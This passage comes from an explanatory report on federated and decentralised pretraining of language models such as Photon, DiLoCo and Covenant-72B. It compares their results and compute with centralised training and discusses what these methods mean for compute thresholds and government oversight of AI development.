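The DES-LOC experiments also provide a fairer comparison with standard centralised training than the Photon paper does. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens, using the same total batch for every method. Standard training averaged 53.8% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for DES-LOC, which communicated 170 times less. Many developers would accept that loss of quality in return for less communication. The researchers had expected a loss and described standard training as the likely "upper bound on performance", although several of them had reported six months earlier that Photon outperformed it.

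Google's study of DiLoCo covers more sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, again with equal text for both methods. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 0.19% lower than standard training's with two workers and 0.29% higher with four. Photon's perplexities at 7 billion parameters correspond to a loss 6.6% lower than standard training's, a difference more than twenty times as large as either of Google's. Extra text or a weak baseline is much more likely to explain such a gap than federation. Google's workers exchanged updates every 30 steps, far more often than Photon's clients, but longer gaps between exchanges made the loss worse in Google's study.

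The Google results support the Flower team's early observation that infrequent averaging harms larger models less. With four workers, DiLoCo's disadvantage shrank from 2% at 35 million parameters to 0.3% at 2.4 billion.

The most direct criticism of Photon came in October 2026 from researchers at the Dutch computing centre SURF and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) call Photon's comparison with centralised training "improper" because its clients took about eight times as many steps as the centralised run for the same amount of text, with higher learning rates for their batch size. This criticism applies to the 125-million-parameter experiments, while the problem in the billion-parameter runs was the extra text.

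Palanciyan and colleagues built their own system on Flower's software and used it to compare centralised and federated training of a 600-million-parameter model, with equal text, steps and total batch size. Centralised training reached a perplexity of 28.2 in under six hours. Federated training across two supercomputers, in the Netherlands and Finland, reached 37.5 in nearly twenty hours. Raising the learning rate then improved the centralised model's perplexity to 24.5. This 13% gain is about as large as the advantage Sani and colleagues report for federated training, so tuning the baseline can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

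However, Palanciyan and colleagues' own federated result looks unusually poor. Their loss was 8.5% higher than with centralised training, while Google found a difference of only 0.2% for two workers and a model of similar size after tuning the settings carefully. Palanciyan and colleagues tested one small model and used DiLoCo's outer optimiser instead of Photon's plain averaging, so they probably overstate how much federation raises the loss.

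## What the work implies for compute concentration and compute governance

Photon's best-supported result is that separate sites can train a language model over ordinary internet links. Its developers hoped this would change who trains such models. Sani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a handful of wealthy companies and institutions dominated pretraining. They also cited a forecast that, by 2026, language models would need more high-quality text than was publicly available. Organisations with private text would then have something the large developers lacked. The team wrote that Photon would help "data-rich actors" become "the protagonists" of pretraining.

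By 2025 Sani and colleagues were imagining consortia of medical researchers or academic laboratories, "instead of only Big Tech training the largest models". Each member would need only a machine or two with one to eight processors, rented from an ordinary cloud provider. The team also explained that adapting somebody else's model was not enough, because anyone who starts from existing weights inherits the original developer's choices of design and data, and the quality of those weights limits what can be built on them.

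### The 30-billion-parameter forecast and Flower Labs' later models

In March 2024, Lane and colleagues expected to reach "at least 30 billion parameter LLMs within 2024". They reached 7 billion that autumn. The 13-billion-parameter run of May 2025 was still unfinished when they described it, and other groups passed 30 billion first.

Collective-1, a model announced in March 2025, came closer to testing the argument about data. Flower Labs planned it with Vana, a network through which people pool and sell access to their personal data. Vana's founder said millions of users would help to train it "in a federated way". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a notice of a WIRED article, *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* (2025), which describes the model as using processors around the world and both public and private data. The project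 therefore involved training across sites, but neither account gives a test result or explains how much the private data contributed. Vana had tens of millions of data points, including messages, sleep records and car telemetry. If 50 million of them were messages of 100 tokens each, they would supply 5 billion tokens, about 5% of what the 7-billion-parameter Photon model processed.

Flower Labs' more recent models don't provide the missing evidence. Flower Labs' *Lizzy-7B* (2026), the announcement of a 7-billion-parameter model for British users, credits the company's research on decentralised training with supplying useful knowledge, but does not say that the model was trained across separate sites. In September, Flower Labs (2026) introduced Endeavor 1.0, a much stronger general-purpose model. It scored 92.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6% for Anthropic's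 Claude Fable 5. The company built Endeavor by further training other developers' open-weight (downloadable) models on new text and for particular tasks, and mentions no federated pretraining. Flower Labs' *Endeavor*, the documentation that also covers version 1.1, gives the same account.

Flower Labs had therefore taken the route that its researchers had called inadequate in 2024. Open weights gave the company a model near the frontier without the cost of pretraining one. But this route lasts only as long as other developers keep releasing good weights. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that decentralised training could matter especially if those developers stop.

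One part of Endeavor's development resembles the original plan. Organisations contribute tasks to a benchmark that runs inside their own systems, and Flower Labs receives the results without the underlying documents. But evaluating a model on private data requires far less cooperation than pretraining one on it.

### Larger runs by other groups

Training the 7-billion-parameter Photon model took about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token and an estimated 92 billion tokens. The same rule gives 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for FlowerLLM.

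| Model and developer | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon 7B, Flower Labs and Cambridge | late 2024 | 7 billion | 92 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
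| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

As of March 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest of these efforts, with about 120 times the compute of Photon's 7-billion-parameter run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closely related to Photon's. Each participant took 30 local steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each block of 4,096 took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept a record of what they had not sent and added most of it to the next update. For most of the run they applied the average update in full, so the method was essentially federated averaging with compression.

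Anyone with suitable hardware could join. A scoring program tested whether participants' updates improved the model's predictions and selected which updates to include. It also compared how much each participant's update improved predictions on their assigned text and on other text, which helped catch people who copied others' work. Photon's developers had not needed to solve the problem of untrusted participants because they could rely on clients they knew.

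Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam questions, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings to short passages, it scored 80.6% to LLaMA's 84.3%. The models had different data and training recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet. They do show that such training can produce a competent model of this size, which Photon had not established. Size did not guarantee competence, though, as the Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested got 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

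### The distance from frontier training

The largest developers still use far more compute than decentralised projects. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs would now use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 and some 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

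Decentralised training has grown faster, at about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends held, it would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that small groups could gather enough processors. It uses Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on people's own computers, as one guide to what volunteers might contribute. At its peak, that network could have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to an earlier generation of frontier models. Kryś and colleagues caution that this total does not translate directly to training, which involves a very different kind of computing. Bitcoin, a more generous comparison, has equipment worth about $30 billion. That would be enough to build an AI data centre that could train a frontier model, although the participants would have to buy different machines.

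Dividing the work also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from Google's DiLoCo experiments that going from one group of processors to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern held up to 10,000 groups, a federation would need six times as much computation as a data centre for the same result. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a federation's total compute overstates what it could achieve. Epoch AI expects decentralised training to keep growing but not to reach the frontier this decade.

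### What stays concentrated

Photon reduces the need for fast links between sites, but each client must still hold and train the whole model. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte H100 has, before counting the memory used to process text. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 terabytes, which helps to explain why Covenant expected every participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s at every site. Clients can save some memory by processing smaller portions of text or moving data off the processors, but an ordinary hospital would not have the hardware to join.

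Pluralis Research instead split the model into seven groups of layers and gave each processor only one group (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). It compressed the signals between groups about a hundredfold so that home internet connections could carry them. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and they could join or leave at any time. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 system. This approach removes much of Photon's hardware requirement, but Pluralis still ran the services that admitted participants and saved copies of the model.

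Photon also kept funding and control centralised. Flower Labs paid for the March 2024 run, and whoever operates the aggregator can select the participants, change the training recipe or stop the run. Kryś and colleagues would reserve "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised" for training that has no central coordinator and runs on computers contributed by a community. By those definitions, Photon's experiments were distributed, although its developers hoped to bring in many independent organisations.

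Large companies can use the same methods to connect their own data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, for developers who cannot get that much electricity in one location. Kryś and colleagues expect this use to reinforce the leading companies' dominance. Google can adopt any improvement that helps a federation of universities, and it has more processors and better links.

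A consortium of ten laboratories with 32 processors each can still train a model that would take any one of them far too long, even if Google could train it much faster. Several European computing centres might do the same with public money. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, has described a project to train a 32-billion-parameter model across different kinds of machine without centralising the data. This project is still a plan, so it is not yet evidence that the institutions would cooperate or that the model would be good.

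Access to private data is the stronger reason for such a consortium, because buying more chips does not give a large company access to records that a hospital refuses to share. But Covenant-72B, Consilience and Pluralis-8B all trained mainly on public web text, so they strengthened the case for pooling processors, while Photon's claim about data has little more support than it had in 2024.

### Why regulators count computation

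Governments that want to oversee AI development need something they can observe before a model is finished. In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the usual case for using computing power for this purpose. Large collections of chips need buildings and electricity, which officials can detect. Chips can't simply be copied as algorithms can, so sellers can withhold them from particular buyers. Officials can also count chips and estimate how many operations they have performed. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments can apply controls at a small number of places.

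Under a compute threshold, a model's legal treatment depends on how many operations its training took. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law on frontier developers that September.

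These numbers are only a rough guide to danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. A model trained with less compute can be more capable than an older, larger one. Endeavor also relies on existing weights, which shows that the compute one company pays for may be a poor measure of its product's abilities.

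Training FlowerLLM took about 1/22,000 of the computation at which the EU's systemic-risk threshold is set, 10²⁵ FLOP, and training Photon's 7-billion-parameter model took about 1/2,600. Both were also well under 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B exceeded 10²³ FLOP but used only about 1/20 of the systemic-risk threshold. All three runs did too little computation for the systemic-risk rules to apply, so dividing the work among sites was not what kept them outside those rules.

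Crossing the EU threshold would take about 3,500 H100s, or roughly 440 Photon clients with eight H100s each, running for 100 days at a third of their peak speed. The billion-parameter Photon experiments used at most eight clients, so they give little indication of whether a federation that large would train well. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, so a group could cross the threshold and still be far below the frontier in compute.

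### Training at many sites and the visibility of developers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a problem for oversight in Photon's early results. In issue 380 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) wrote that a government can control one large data centre but would find it much harder to control hundreds of servers working together over long distances. He also warned against reading too much into a model with fewer parameters than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. In issue 409, published in April 2025, Clark (2025) suggested that "loose federations of organizations" might become a new kind of AI developer. He noted that much AI policy assumes only a few companies can gather enough compute to train powerful systems.

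In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues warned that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. To detect this, the companies would have to identify their customers and share information, but they were not developing the necessary systems quickly enough. A network with no central operator would also make it harder to shut down training or decide who was responsible for the model. No training system was fully decentralised at the time.

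Photon creates little confusion about responsibility, because its aggregator has an identifiable operator. A consortium would need to decide in advance who answers for the finished model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though officials must judge each case. This approach works for a group of universities with a contract but is much less useful for a network of anonymous volunteers.

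Other researchers think the threat to oversight is exaggerated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Heim and fellow compute-governance researcher Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply frontier-scale compute, even if they spread the work across several locations. Governments could monitor these companies' chip purchases and ask cloud companies about customers who rent many processors. Splitting a frontier run among smaller buildings would still require substantial facilities and large fibre-optic projects to connect them.

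This is a persuasive argument about frontier training, and the history of decentralised runs supports it. In March 2026, Clark estimated in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model. The argument is less reassuring about the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, which a federation could reach with thousands of chips and without building anything large enough to attract attention. The law would still apply, since the threshold is based on total computation wherever the processors are, but officials might have more trouble finding out that the run had happened. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate if its enforcement depends on large data centres.

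Reinforcement learning could add to that difficulty. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from scores on its answers. Many computers can generate the attempts separately, with less communication than pretraining needs. In 2025, Prime Intellect used such a network to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralised training was the cause. Heim and Pilz's argument relies on frontier training needing large facilities or very fast connections, but a growing share of that training is reinforcement learning, which has less need of either.
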